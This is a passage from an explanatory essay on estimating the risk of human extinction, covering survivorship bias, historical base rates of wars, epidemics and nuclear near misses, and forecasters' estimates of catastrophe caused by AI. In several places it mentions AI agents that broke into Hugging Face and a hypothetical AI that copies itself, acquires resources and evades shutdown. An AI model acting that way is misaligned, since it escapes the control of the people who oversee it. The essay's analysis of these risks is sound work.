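where *r* is the yearly extinction rate and *t* is the length of the record. The first factor is the same for every value of *r*, so it cancels, just as the survival factor did for Jack.

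The cancellation works only if the timing of the step is independent of the danger, an assumption Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also make. Turchin and two anonymous co-authors, who defended the anthropic shadow in 2022, suggest how that assumption could fail. Intelligence helps animals cope with change, so it may be more likely to evolve on an unstable planet close to disaster. If so, the first factor would be larger for dangerous planets, and survival would be weaker evidence of safety. That is possible, but the effect would have to be enormous to overcome a likelihood of one in a million.

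### Hazards with no history

Thomas seems more likely to be right than the defenders of the anthropic shadow, so the limits on natural risk probably stand. If the defenders were right, human survival would not be evidence that natural risk is low, but the survival of other species still would be.

The dispute makes only a small difference for nuclear weapons. 81 years of survival are weak evidence against a high yearly risk of extinction if Thomas is right, and would be no evidence if the anthropic shadow were complete.

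The dispute over survivorship bias makes no difference for a superintelligent system, because humanity has no record of surviving alongside one. Even if the bias made a survival record useless as evidence of safety, that would not be evidence of danger.

Turchin and his co-authors argue that the shadow also matters for new human actions. If the Earth has avoided disaster by luck, some natural system may be close to breaking point, and a small push could be enough to cause a disaster. Their main example is greenhouse gas emissions that take the climate past an unknown threshold. Thomas's reasoning weakens this argument, because a planet that has supported life for billions of years is more likely to be stable than lucky. But a planet that has withstood many natural shocks could still be harmed by a human action unlike any of them.

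The shadow also hides only events that would probably have killed everyone. If a catastrophe had a 50% chance of happening and people had a 99% chance of surviving it, 49.7% of survivors would find it in their past. So even if Thomas were wrong, the record of wars, epidemics and nuclear near misses would be almost free of this bias.

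## What do wars, epidemics and nuclear near misses say about worse disasters?

Many disasters have killed millions of people, but none has caused human extinction. Engineers face a similar gap in flood records. They may have a century of measurements for a river but need to know how high it will rise once in a thousand years, so they work out how quickly floods become rarer as they get larger and extend the pattern. If deadly disasters also follow a regular pattern, perhaps the record of wars and epidemics could show how likely extinction is.

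### Disasters that killed 1% of humanity

By one count, 11 disasters since 1500 have each killed at least 1% of the world's people within a decade, which implies about a 2% chance of such a disaster each year. The count comes from *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, a LessWrong post by Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. His *Base Rates for Catastrophe* sets out the data. Steinhardt, who is not a historian, took the death tolls from Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters, and divided each toll by the world population at the start of the event.

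| Disaster | Years | Share of humanity killed |
|---|---|---|
| Second World War | 1939–1945 | 3.1% |
| Spanish flu | 1918–1920 | 2.2% |
| Cocoliztli epidemic, Mexico | 1545–1548 | 1.7% |
| Deccan famine, India | 1630–1632 | 1.4% |
| Famines in east-central China | 1907–1911 | 1.3% |
| Smallpox in Mexico | 1519–1520 | 1.3% |
| Bengal famine | 1769–1773 | 1.2% |
| Famines in India, China, Brazil and elsewhere | 1876–1879 | 1.2% |
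| Chalisa famine, India | 1783–1784 | 1.2% |
| Doji bara famine, India | 1789–1793 | 1.2% |
| First World War | 1914–1918 | 1.1% |

At 2% a year, the chance of at least one such disaster in a century is 87%. The list ends in 1945, but at that rate a gap of 81 years would happen about 19% of the time, so the gap is only weak evidence that the danger has fallen. There is better evidence that the danger of famine has fallen, because farming and food storage have improved. Without the six famines, the rate would be just under 1% a year, or about 60% a century.

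No disaster on the list killed 10% of humanity. Steinhardt estimated the rate of disasters that large, 0.2% a year, by fitting a curve to the smaller ones. On that curve, a disaster ten times as deadly is a tenth as frequent. His data from before 1500 include two disasters that killed more than 10%, the Black Death (27%) and the sixth-century Plague of Justinian (15%). Two in about 2,000 years is 0.1% a year, half the rate from the curve.

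The older death tolls are very uncertain. Steinhardt's figure for the Black Death is 122 million, more than the population of Europe at the time, so many of the deaths must have been in places with poorer records. He gives 39 million for the Plague of Justinian, while *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) gives 25 million. Both figures are above 10% of humanity at the time. What We Owe the Future's *What was the deadliest natural catastrophe* (2023) also warns that the sources vary in reliability. It started from a Wikipedia list, so it is not an independent check on which events belong in the count.

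Other datasets give roughly similar rates. Steinhardt's three epidemics in five centuries imply a rate of about 0.6% a year. Duke-NUS's *Large pandemics are statistically more likely than we thought* describes a separate study of past epidemics that estimated the yearly chance of a pandemic as deadly as the Spanish flu at 0.3% to 1.9%.

*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) describes the best comparison for wars, a dataset of 565 conflicts over the past 2,000 years. Conflicts that killed the equivalent of at least 50 million people today, or about 0.7% of humanity, began 104 years apart on average. Steinhardt counts only two wars in five centuries, partly because his threshold is higher and partly because he excludes anything that lasted more than a decade. That rule leaves out the wars of China's Three Kingdoms period, which killed about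 19% of humanity over almost a century, the largest share of any conflict in Cirillo and Taleb's data.

The definition of a global catastrophe can affect the count more than the data do. *Four Global Catastrophic Risks* counts five since 1900, or one every 25 years, but it includes the Great Depression because its definition covers economic losses, so its figure can't be compared with a count of deaths.

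### Why a few wars account for most of the deaths

Half of the wars between states since 1823 killed fewer than about 7,900 people in battle, while the Second World War killed 16.6 million, about 2,100 times as many. The distribution of battle deaths has a fat tail, which means that extremely deadly wars are rare but account for much of the total.

Wars vary in severity far more than people vary in height. Height has a thin tail, with nobody even twice as tall as the average person. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) calculates that if Americans' heights varied as much as wars do, but with the same average as now, about 180 million Americans would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

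Lewis Fry Richardson, an English scientist and pacifist who drove ambulances in the First World War, argued that the sizes of wars follow a power law. In such a law, the chance that a war kills at least *x* people is

P(at least *x* deaths) = (*x*/*m*)^−*a*

where *m* is the size at which the pattern begins and *a* is the tail exponent. The smaller *a* is, the more slowly wars become rarer as they get deadlier.

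*Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) tested Richardson's claim on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths fit a power law with a tail exponent of about 0.53. Under this power law, a war ten times as deadly is about 30% as frequent, so frequency falls much more slowly with severity than in Steinhardt's curve.

With an exponent below 1, the average death toll keeps rising as larger wars occur, so the past average is a poor guide to the next century. Long quiet periods are also normal. Only five wars with more than about 26,600 battle deaths began between 1940 and 2003, compared with ten between 1914 and 1939. Clauset simulated histories in which the danger never changed, and 62% of them contained a period at least as peaceful as the one after 1940. His model gives a 43% chance per century of another war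 as deadly as the Second World War. The peace would have to last about another hundred years before researchers could distinguish it from luck using statistics alone.

Critics have disputed the claim that nothing has changed. Human Progress' *A New Entry in the Decline of War Debate* quotes a reply that divides battle deaths by world population, moves the start of the peaceful period to 1950 and includes civil wars. With these three changes, the reply rejects the hypothesis of no change. Clauset objects that the population has grown so fast that dividing by it makes almost any series seem to decline. For extinction, though, the share of people killed matters more than the number. *Variance of the annual conflict and epidemic/pandemic deaths* finds that the share killed in conflicts each year has fallen since 1400, but the trend explains only about 8% of the variation.

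In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) studied how wars become so large by comparing battle deaths from one year to the next in conflicts between 1946 and 2008. Deaths were about as likely to grow tenfold, or even a hundredfold, as to fall by the same factor. Very large civil wars tended to become less intense, while wars between states remained at risk of escalating further. However, the evidence on wars between states is thin, because only 18 lasted long enough to compare one year with another.

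### A tail that has to stop

Cirillo and Taleb found that the average death toll of wars seems to be infinite, which is impossible because a war cannot kill more people than are alive. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) describes the same problem with the death tolls of epidemics.

Cirillo and Taleb's solution is to stretch the scale near the limit. If *H* is the world population and *Y* is the number of deaths, they replace *Y* with approximately

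*Z* = −*H* × ln(1 − *Y*/*H*)

For a war that kills 1% of humanity, *Z* and *Y* are almost the same. As *Y* approaches the whole population, *Z* grows without limit, which makes it possible to fit an ordinary fat-tailed curve to *Z* and convert the results back. Among wars that killed the equivalent of at least 145,000 people today, the observed average is 17.7 million deaths. The corrected average is 36.9 million, about twice as high, because the curve allows for larger wars than any that have happened so far.

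The correction helps estimate average losses, but it can't show how likely extinction is. Killing everyone corresponds to an infinite *Z*, which has zero probability under the curve. Killing 99.99995% of people, roughly the threshold for extinction, corresponds to a *Z* of 14.5 times the world population, which has a small but positive probability. This difference comes from the choice of a logarithm rather than from observations, since no conflict in the data killed more than 19% of humanity. Cirillo and Taleb write that people now have the technology to kill everyone, but their statistics don't test that claim.

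### One in 27

Suppose someone ignores the limit and extends Clauset's curve to the present population of 8.2 billion, which is about 493 times the number of battle deaths in the Second World War. Among wars at least that deadly, the share that would kill everyone is

493^−0.53 ≈ 0.037, or about one in 27

Clauset's model produces a war the size of World War II every 161 years on average, so a war would cause extinction about once every 4,300 years. His margin of error for the exponent puts the chance that a war of that size causes extinction between one in 17 and one in 41. Starting from World War II's 70 million total deaths, civilians included, would make the chance about one in 12.

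The same curve also predicts, absurdly, that about 30% of wars large enough to kill everyone would kill at least 82 billion people, ten times as many as exist. The next table shows its predictions for wars that leave survivors.

| Share of humanity a war kills, at least | Chance that it kills everyone, by the curve |
|---|---|
| 0.2% (battle deaths of the Second World War) | 4% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 30% |
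| 50% | 69% |
| 90% | 95% |

The curve's flaw is clearest in the last row. Going from 90% of humanity to everyone adds only 11% to the death toll, so it is a small step on the curve. But a war that killed 90% of people would leave 820 million survivors, spread over every continent, and killing them would be a very different task from killing the first 90%.

Wars grow because governments can recruit more soldiers, build more weapons and bring in more allies. That takes a working state, a large population and an enemy worth fighting. A war that destroyed most of humanity would also destroy the armies and factories that kept it going. The survivors would mostly be people neither side had a reason to attack or a way to reach. Epidemics are limited in a similar way, because they run short of people to infect.

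Losses among indigenous Americans show that epidemics can kill far more than a third or a half of a local population. Millett and Snyder-Beattie report that after European diseases arrived, the Massachusett lost 86% of their people, the Quiripi-Unquachog 95%, and the Western Abenaki 98%. These losses still fall far short of the extinction threshold, since a 98% loss worldwide would leave 164 million people alive. Each also happened in a small region, to people who had no immunity to several new diseases.

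Steinhardt's curve has a different problem. Extended to 100% of humanity, it predicts an extinction about once every 5,000 years. At that rate, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be exp(−40), which is effectively zero. The curve may apply only to the modern world, because ancient wars and epidemics couldn't cross oceans, but in that case the disasters of earlier centuries are weak evidence about the danger now.

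### How much depends on the curve?

Other curves besides Clauset's power law also fit the data on war deaths. In the comments on *Can a war cause human extinction*, a post by Vasco Grilo on the Effective Altruism Forum, Grilo and researcher Stephen Clare argued about how to extrapolate from those data. Clare had used a power law to estimate that war carries a yearly extinction risk of about 0.0124%, or 1 in 8,000. Grilo got almost the same result with a power law, but a closely related curve that fitted the data slightly better gave a risk of exactly zero.

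Grilo then tried 111 types of curve and took the median of the results, about 1 in 16 trillion a year. Clare accepted that his own estimate had been too high but thought Grilo's was much too low. He argued that the Second World War was so large partly because new weapons and global connections had made larger wars possible, and that technology has changed what is possible again since then. He also worried that nobody could ever find enough evidence to overcome such a tiny starting figure. Grilo replied that the figure was neither his best guess about the real risk nor something people should formally update from, though he saw some merit in doing so. He added that defences usually improve along with weapons.

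Clare's objection is good, because a median of many curves fitted to past wars can't account for weapons that didn't exist when those wars were fought. But it also applies to his own power law. The curves differ mainly in a range that no war has reached, so the data can't show whether zero or 1 in 8,000 is the better estimate.

They also disagreed about what to count. Clare preferred deaths per war, the usual measure in research on war, while Grilo preferred the share of humanity killed each year. Grilo pointed out that a war could kill 8 billion people over a century without causing extinction, as long as people kept having children. The world population grew by almost 5% during the Second World War. His measure is better suited to extinction, but it treats each year of a long war as a separate event, so it understates how likely one terrible year is to lead to another.

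Millett and Snyder-Beattie are more open about the final step, from mass death to extinction. They extend a power law to estimate that about one war in 10,000 would kill more than 5 billion people, then assume that 10% of the biological wars on that scale would lead to extinction. They call their method naive, and the 10% is a guess, but including it makes clear that the estimate needs a second probability, which a single curve doesn't show.

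### Nuclear near misses

A near miss is an event that almost led to catastrophe but didn't. The Cold War produced several well-documented ones:

- **October 1960:** an American early-warning radar in Greenland indicated a Soviet missile attack with 99.9% certainty. It had picked up the rising Moon.
- **January 1961:** a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A single low-voltage switch prevented one of them from exploding.
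- **October 1962:** during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain wanted to fire it and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, objected.
- **November 1979:** American air-defence computers showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live system. Officers checked the warning sensors and found no missiles.
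- **September 1983:** a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds.

*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) covers 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war, in what may be the largest collection of such cases.

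Pessimists see these cases as signs of a fragile system. Chatham House, a British policy institute, argues that deterrence is not the only plausible reason nuclear war has been avoided. On several occasions individuals prevented disaster, often by disobeying protocol. Leaders still depend on warning systems that can be wrong, and they may have only minutes to decide.

An optimist can answer that the safeguards worked. In 1979, the officers checked the warning against independent sensors, which were there for that purpose. Petrov's post existed so that a person could judge whether an alarm was real. Even at Goldsboro, the last safety device worked. Dozens of failures without a war may mean there are enough layers of protection to cope when any one of them fails.

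Which side is right depends on whether the layers fail independently. If a false alarm must pass three independent checks that each fail one time in ten, all three will fail once in a thousand alarms. But during a crisis, officers and leaders may already expect an attack, and that fear can weaken every check at once. The chance that all three fail could then be close to one in ten. The 1979 and 1983 alarms came at tense times, but not during a confrontation like that of October 1962, so they are weaker evidence of how the checks would work in a crisis that severe.

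### From incidents to probabilities

A count of near misses doesn't by itself give a probability of war. If each of the 60 incidents had the same chance *p* of leading to nuclear war, the chance that none did would be (1 − *p*)^60. That is 55% if *p* is 1%, about 5% if *p* is 5%, and 0.2% if *p* is 10%. By the one-tenth cutoff used earlier for natural risks, the record rules out values of *p* above about 3.8%.

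Counting the incidents adds almost nothing to the estimate of yearly risk. Sixty incidents in the 73 years from 1945 to 2018 is 0.82 a year, and multiplying that by the 3.8% limit on *p* gives a yearly limit of about 3.1%. Dividing 2.3 by 73 years, without counting any incidents, gives almost the same result. Twice as many incidents would have halved the limit on *p* and left the yearly limit unchanged. To learn more from near misses, researchers have to know how close each one came, which is much harder to measure.

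One way to do this is with a fault tree, a diagram that breaks an accident down into the smaller failures that would have to happen together. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) combines fault trees with a model of random false alarms to study how the United States or Russia might launch missiles by mistake. The method can show which safeguard would reduce the danger most, but it requires a probability for every branch, including how a president would react to a warning that no president has yet received. Baum and colleagues built a broader model of the ways a nuclear war could start but did not estimate the probability of one, because that would have needed more analysis than one paper could provide.

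In *What Are the Odds?* (2013), Lundgren considered three routes to nuclear war: an international crisis, an accident or misperception, and a conventional war that escalates. He concluded that the expected probability of nuclear war over the previous 66 years had been more than 50%, although none happened. Hellman points out that a probability of nuclear war means nothing without a stated period. Spread evenly over the 66 years, Lundgren's estimate is a little over 1% a year.

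More recent estimates are lower. In 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey of 110 experts on nuclear issues, whose median estimate was a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. A group of forecasters with strong records of accuracy estimated 1%. Over about 21 years, these estimates equal roughly 0.24% and 0.05% a year. Part of the gap with Lundgren is due to definition, since a small nuclear war could kill fewer than 10 million people. The rest is a matter of judgement, because no one can check either group's accuracy on an event that has never happened.

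All these figures concern the first factor of a longer calculation:

P(extinction through catastrophe) = P(catastrophe) × P(extinction, given the catastrophe)

The records of wars, epidemics and near misses are reasonable evidence that the chance of a major disaster is far from negligible. If the past five centuries are any guide, a disaster that kills 1% of humanity is more likely than not in the coming century. One that kills 10% has perhaps a 10% to 20% chance. To estimate whether such a disaster would lead to extinction, we need studies of what would happen to the survivors, such as the models of nuclear winter in which about a billion people remain alive.

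The second factor also depends on what causes the catastrophe. No dataset of past wars or epidemics shows how much more likely extinction would be if an agent set out to find the survivors.

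## Which precedents fit the arrival of a more capable agent, and what probabilities do forecasters draw?

The records of wars and epidemics can't show how likely an agent more capable than people would be to cause human extinction. Estimating a base rate for that requires choosing other past cases for comparison, and the choice can change the estimate from about 1% to over 90%. People in the debate mostly choose past inventions, failed predictions of doom, species that met humans, or peoples who met stronger conquerors.

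### Past inventions

AI is an invention, and no invention has caused human extinction so far. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander (2023) imagines someone counting a hundred major inventions since agriculture began. Laplace's rule then gives a 1 in 102 chance, or about 1%, that the next one will cause extinction.

This class fits present AI fairly well. Companies develop AI to sell it, and people have usually been able to make a new technology safer after its first accidents. The class fits a superintelligent system less well, because technologies like the printing press can't make plans or resist being switched off.

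The 1% estimate also depends on counting inventions, such as the plough, that could never have killed everyone. If we count only nuclear weapons and genetic engineering as serious tests, there are two cases instead of a hundred, and the rule gives 1 in 4. That isn't a good estimate either, because it comes mostly from the rule's starting assumption of 50%.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom explains in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) why a long run of safe inventions proves little. He compares inventing to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom thinks nobody has drawn a black ball because of luck rather than care.

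Bostrom's main example is the atomic bomb. When Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he couldn't have known how hard it would be to build a weapon. The bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines that a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Any capable science student could then have destroyed a city, and no government could have kept the method secret for long.

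A hundred safe draws are good evidence that black balls are uncommon, but not that there are none. If one ball in 1,000 is black, the chance of drawing 100 without a black one is 90%, but someone who kept drawing would probably draw one within about 700 draws. The order of the draws also isn't random, because people tend to invent things that need little knowledge and energy first. Later inventions may therefore be more dangerous, although defences may improve too.

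Bostrom's claim that we have been lucky assumes that some possible invention is a black ball, which he accepts is an open question. He also sets the threshold for devastation well below extinction, at the death of 15% of the world's people or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The urn is therefore a good reason to distrust the 1% estimate, but we can't derive a better one from it.

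### Failed predictions of doom

People have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong. The American preacher William Miller convinced thousands of followers that Christ would return in 1844. In the 1990s, many people feared that computers everywhere would fail on 1 January 2000. A sceptic who puts warnings about AI in the same class will give them a probability close to zero.

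Every past prediction of human extinction must have failed, because people are still here to examine them. By Thomas's reasoning about survivors, these failures are still evidence that such predictions are seldom right. But this evidence is about the average prediction, and some predictions have much better grounds than others. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. Past failed predictions would not have helped them answer this, and they instead calculated how fast the burning air would lose energy.

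*Rock is Strong*, Zvi Mowshowitz's response to another of Alexander's essays, discusses a security guard in a shop that hardly anyone wants to rob. The noises he hears are almost always the wind, so he adopts the rule that they are never robbers. If he hears 500 noises a year and robbers come once in twenty years, the rule is right 9,999 times out of 10,000, but it fails in the one case the shop hired him to catch.

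Some predictions also failed because people acted on them. Programmers spent years fixing the Y2K bug before 2000, so the lack of major disruption that New Year is weak evidence that the bug was harmless. Warnings about AI might fail for the same reason, which would not justify ignoring them.

A narrower version of this class contains only warnings about AI. The argument is that safety researchers worried about one generation of models, which turned out to be safe, and then worried about the next. That record has looked weaker since AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, though the attack was nowhere near a global catastrophe. The record also covers only systems that depend on people to keep them running.

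### Species that met humans

Alexander counters with a more alarming class, the dozen or so times that a more intelligent human species supposedly wiped out its predecessor. If all twelve cases ended in extinction, Laplace's rule, which gave 1% for inventions, gives a 93% chance that the thirteenth will too.

The dozen cases are weaker precedents than they look, because an ancestral species can gradually turn into its successor without anyone being killed, and *Homo erectus* survived long after newer human species appeared. Neanderthals are a closer parallel, because they lived at the same time as modern humans and then disappeared. Bostrom thinks our technological superiority probably contributed. Others suspect modern humans had more surviving children. The two groups also interbred, so many living people carry some Neanderthal DNA.

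The class becomes much larger if it includes every species that has met humans. Raemon (2025), in *How many species has humanity driven extinct?*, asked LessWrong readers for a reliable minimum. One cited the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which lists 927 species as extinct since 1500 and another 1,381 as probably extinct. The organisation is slow to declare a species extinct because a mistake could end efforts to save it. Another reader added 168 large animals lost around the end of the last Ice Age, but noted that humans may not have caused every loss.

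People have clearly caused most recent extinctions. De Vos, Joppa and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating the normal background rate of species extinction*, used fossils and family trees built from DNA to estimate how often species die out naturally. They found a rate of about one extinction per ten million species per year, a tenth of the usual benchmark, and concluded that the present rate is about 1,000 times the natural one.

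The losses are small as a share of all species, though. There are about a million species of insect alone, so 927 is less than 0.1% of the total. The true share must be higher, because nobody has checked on most insects. The share is far higher for large land mammals. North America lost roughly 70% of its genera of large mammals around the end of the Ice Age, while Africa lost about 20%.

The cause of those losses is disputed, because in the Americas people arrived as the climate was changing. *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by kpurens, argues that people were mainly responsible. American animals had survived many similar climate changes, and extinctions also followed human arrival in Australia and Polynesia. This is a good argument against climate as the only cause, but people and climate change could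 both have contributed.

People have generally wiped out animals that they hunted for food or whose land they took, and have mostly failed to exterminate pests. Mammoths died out, though probably nobody wanted them to. Rats and mosquitoes have survived determined efforts to get rid of them, and people have cleared rats from many islands but never from a continent. A species' survival has depended more on how many young it has, how widely it lives and what it can eat than on whether people wanted it gone.

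Humans are large and breed slowly, like mammoths, but they are also numerous, widespread and able to eat almost anything, like rats. Unlike either, they can recognise an enemy, warn one another and plan a defence. Intelligence alone isn't enough to exterminate a rival. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice, but they couldn't wipe out the mice around them. If human intelligence differs from a chimpanzee's in kind, a superintelligent system could be a further step of that size or just a faster version of us.

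In the post, kpurens draws some hope from Africa, where large animals had evolved alongside people, and from dogs, which became people's partners. The African case probably doesn't transfer well to AI, because animals there had hundreds of thousands of years to adapt as human hunters improved, whereas AI systems can change greatly within a year. Dogs have done well because people like them and find them useful. Humanity would be comfortable in that position only as long as AI systems liked people and found them useful.

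The largest difference is that people design AI systems, whereas mammoths had no part in creating humans. People choose how to train these systems, test them before release and can still switch them off. Applying this class of precedents to AI means assuming that this influence will have ended or failed by the time a superintelligent system competes with people for land and energy.

### Conquered peoples

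Conquest is the closest precedent in one respect, because the weaker side could plan, negotiate and fight back. Bostrom writes that European ships and weapons could count as a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, who had not invented them. Indigenous Americans suffered enormous losses, mostly from disease, but survived.

Complete destruction was rare, though it happened to some smaller groups. Historians usually regard the Beothuk of Newfoundland as extinct, and the last known member died in 1829. In Tasmania, violence and disease reduced several thousand Aboriginal people to a few hundred within about thirty years of British settlement. Thousands of their descendants are alive today, although writers long described them as extinct. In this class of precedents, then, whole peoples rarely died out, but they very often lost control of their land and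 government.

Conquerors often had reasons to leave people alive. They wanted workers, taxpayers, converts and trading partners, and some had a conscience or answered to others who did. Britain gained a great deal from the labour and taxes of India, where most people survived its rule. In Tasmania, settlers mainly wanted the land, and the people living there were an obstacle to taking it.

A superintelligent system might treat people as the British treated Indians while it needed human labour, and as the settlers treated Aboriginal Tasmanians once robots could do the work. But its makers could try to shape its goals, which nobody could do with an invading army.

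### Is an unprecedented event safe by default?

The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Alexander was answering, argued that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of a radical new technology, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press. He thought that people who think about AI for long enough will talk themselves into pessimism, because destruction is easier to imagine than the many ways in which things might hold together. Cowen considered extinction from AI a distant possibility, like any other specific future, and thought society should go ahead with the technology.

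Alexander uses the term "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy" for the argument that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, the fact that no alien ship has ever killed anyone wouldn't be a reason to relax, because no alien ship has ever come.

He also argues that extinction isn't improbable merely because it is one of many possible outcomes. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders who want uranium, and someone could list a hundred possibilities in which only one has them killing everyone. That doesn't make the chance 1%, because whoever writes the list decides how finely to divide it. A lack of proof doesn't make the chance zero either. He recalls that early in the Covid-19 pandemic, doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, when nobody had yet done a study.

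Alexander's own rule for total uncertainty is to start at 50%, which has a similar flaw. Someone who knew nothing about AI could give a 50% chance each to AI killing everyone, killing half of humanity, and killing nobody, but only one of these can happen, so their probabilities can't add up to 150%. Alexander doesn't use the rule for AI, however. In 2023 he estimated a 33% chance of extinction, based on having thought about the arguments.

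The better sceptical reply is that an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, whichever reference class it belongs to. Extinction from AI would take many steps. Someone has to build a superintelligent system, it has to acquire a dangerous goal, people have to lose control of it, and it has to reach everyone. If there are five steps and each has a 60% chance, the chance of all five is only about 8%. Sceptics add that most of the evidence for each step is theoretical, and that long chains of plausible reasoning have often turned out to be wrong.

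People worried about AI answer that survival also takes many steps. Developers have to solve difficult technical problems, competing companies have to be careful, and governments have to stop anyone who isn't. Five such steps, each 60% likely, would make survival only 8% likely. Both calculations treat the steps as independent and ignore every other route to the same outcome, so neither is reliable on its own.

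The sceptics are right to ask for strong evidence, but how strong it has to be depends on how likely a person thought extinction was beforehand. Someone who starts at 1 in 1,000 needs evidence that favours danger by about 1,000 to 1 before extinction seems as likely as not, while someone who starts at 1 in 3 needs evidence that favours it by only 2 to 1.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, 169 people in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament estimated the chances of various disasters and tried to change one another's minds. Some were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. Others were superforecasters, who have a record of predicting accurately up to about two years ahead. The overall medians come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). The experts' figures for AI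 come from the AI specialists.

| Median estimate for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors, a threshold close to the usual estimates of a minimum viable population.

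The medians suggest that the groups disagreed far more about whether AI would cause a catastrophe than about whether such a catastrophe would kill everyone. Dividing each group's chance of extinction by its chance of catastrophe gives a rough estimate of the second probability, which is 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. The difficulty of killing everyone was one of the main arguments for low numbers, but it doesn't seem to be the main source of the gap.

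For nuclear war, the superforecasters' medians were 4% for catastrophe and 0.074% for extinction, and dividing the second by the first gives about 2%. They apparently thought an AI catastrophe was roughly ten times as likely as a nuclear one to end in extinction. They also thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. So even the sceptical side of the tournament thought AI added a distinct danger.

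These numbers are all judgements, and they may partly reflect who was asked. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The wording of a question can also change the answers enormously. Members of the public gave a median chance of extinction of 5% when the organisers asked for a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when asked for an answer as "1 in X" and shown examples of rare events. Wording probably sways practised forecasters less, but nobody has shown how much less.

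Four months of discussion changed few forecasters' minds, although the organisers paid participants for being persuasive. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, particularly on questions about the distant future, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long run, and they overestimated how worried the others were.

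### Why the two camps stayed apart

The two sides may have disagreed because they hadn't argued for long enough or hadn't understood each other. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. For eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

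The two groups understood each other well but still disagreed. The sceptics' median estimate for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited something outside the discussion, the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

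The figures are for existential catastrophe, which was defined to include both extinction and a collapse in which fewer than a million people remained for at least a million years. They are still close to figures for extinction alone, because a disaster that left a billion survivors with a chance to recover wouldn't count.

The groups agreed on more than their headline forecasts suggest. Both gave AI about a 90% chance of outperforming people in more than 95% of economically important kinds of mental work by 2100. The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, of a very bad outcome within the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or a severe fall in well-being. They differed mainly on timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

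Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the two groups started from different precedents. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from what happened to other species, especially large mammals, when more intelligent humans arrived. Many sceptics expected AI to remain a tool, with effects similar to the internet's. On that view, the relevant precedents for AI are past inventions rather than the arrival of humans.

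The researchers then looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might bring the groups closer to agreement. The best one was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside a test. The concerned group's median forecast was 25%, and the sceptics' was 1%. But learning the answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face don't meet the question's criteria, because they couldn't keep themselves running.

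### Same evidence, different starting points

Under Bayes' rule, two reasonable people can accept the same evidence and still disagree widely because they started with different probabilities. Suppose Anna sees a superintelligent system as one more invention, and Ben sees it as a more intelligent species. Laplace's rule gives Anna a starting probability of extinction of 1 in 102, or odds of 1 to 101, and gives Ben 13 in 14, or odds of 13 to 1.

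METR then reports that an AI system has copied itself to rented computers, earned the money to pay for them and evaded shutdown. Anna and Ben agree that this report is ten times as probable if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. Each multiplies their odds by ten, so Anna's become 10 to 101 and Ben's become 130 to 1. If the evidence had been equally strong in the other direction, they would have divided by ten.

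| | Starting class | At the start | After alarming evidence | After reassuring evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Inventions | 1% | 9% | 0.1% |
| Ben | Successor species | 93% | 99% | 57% |

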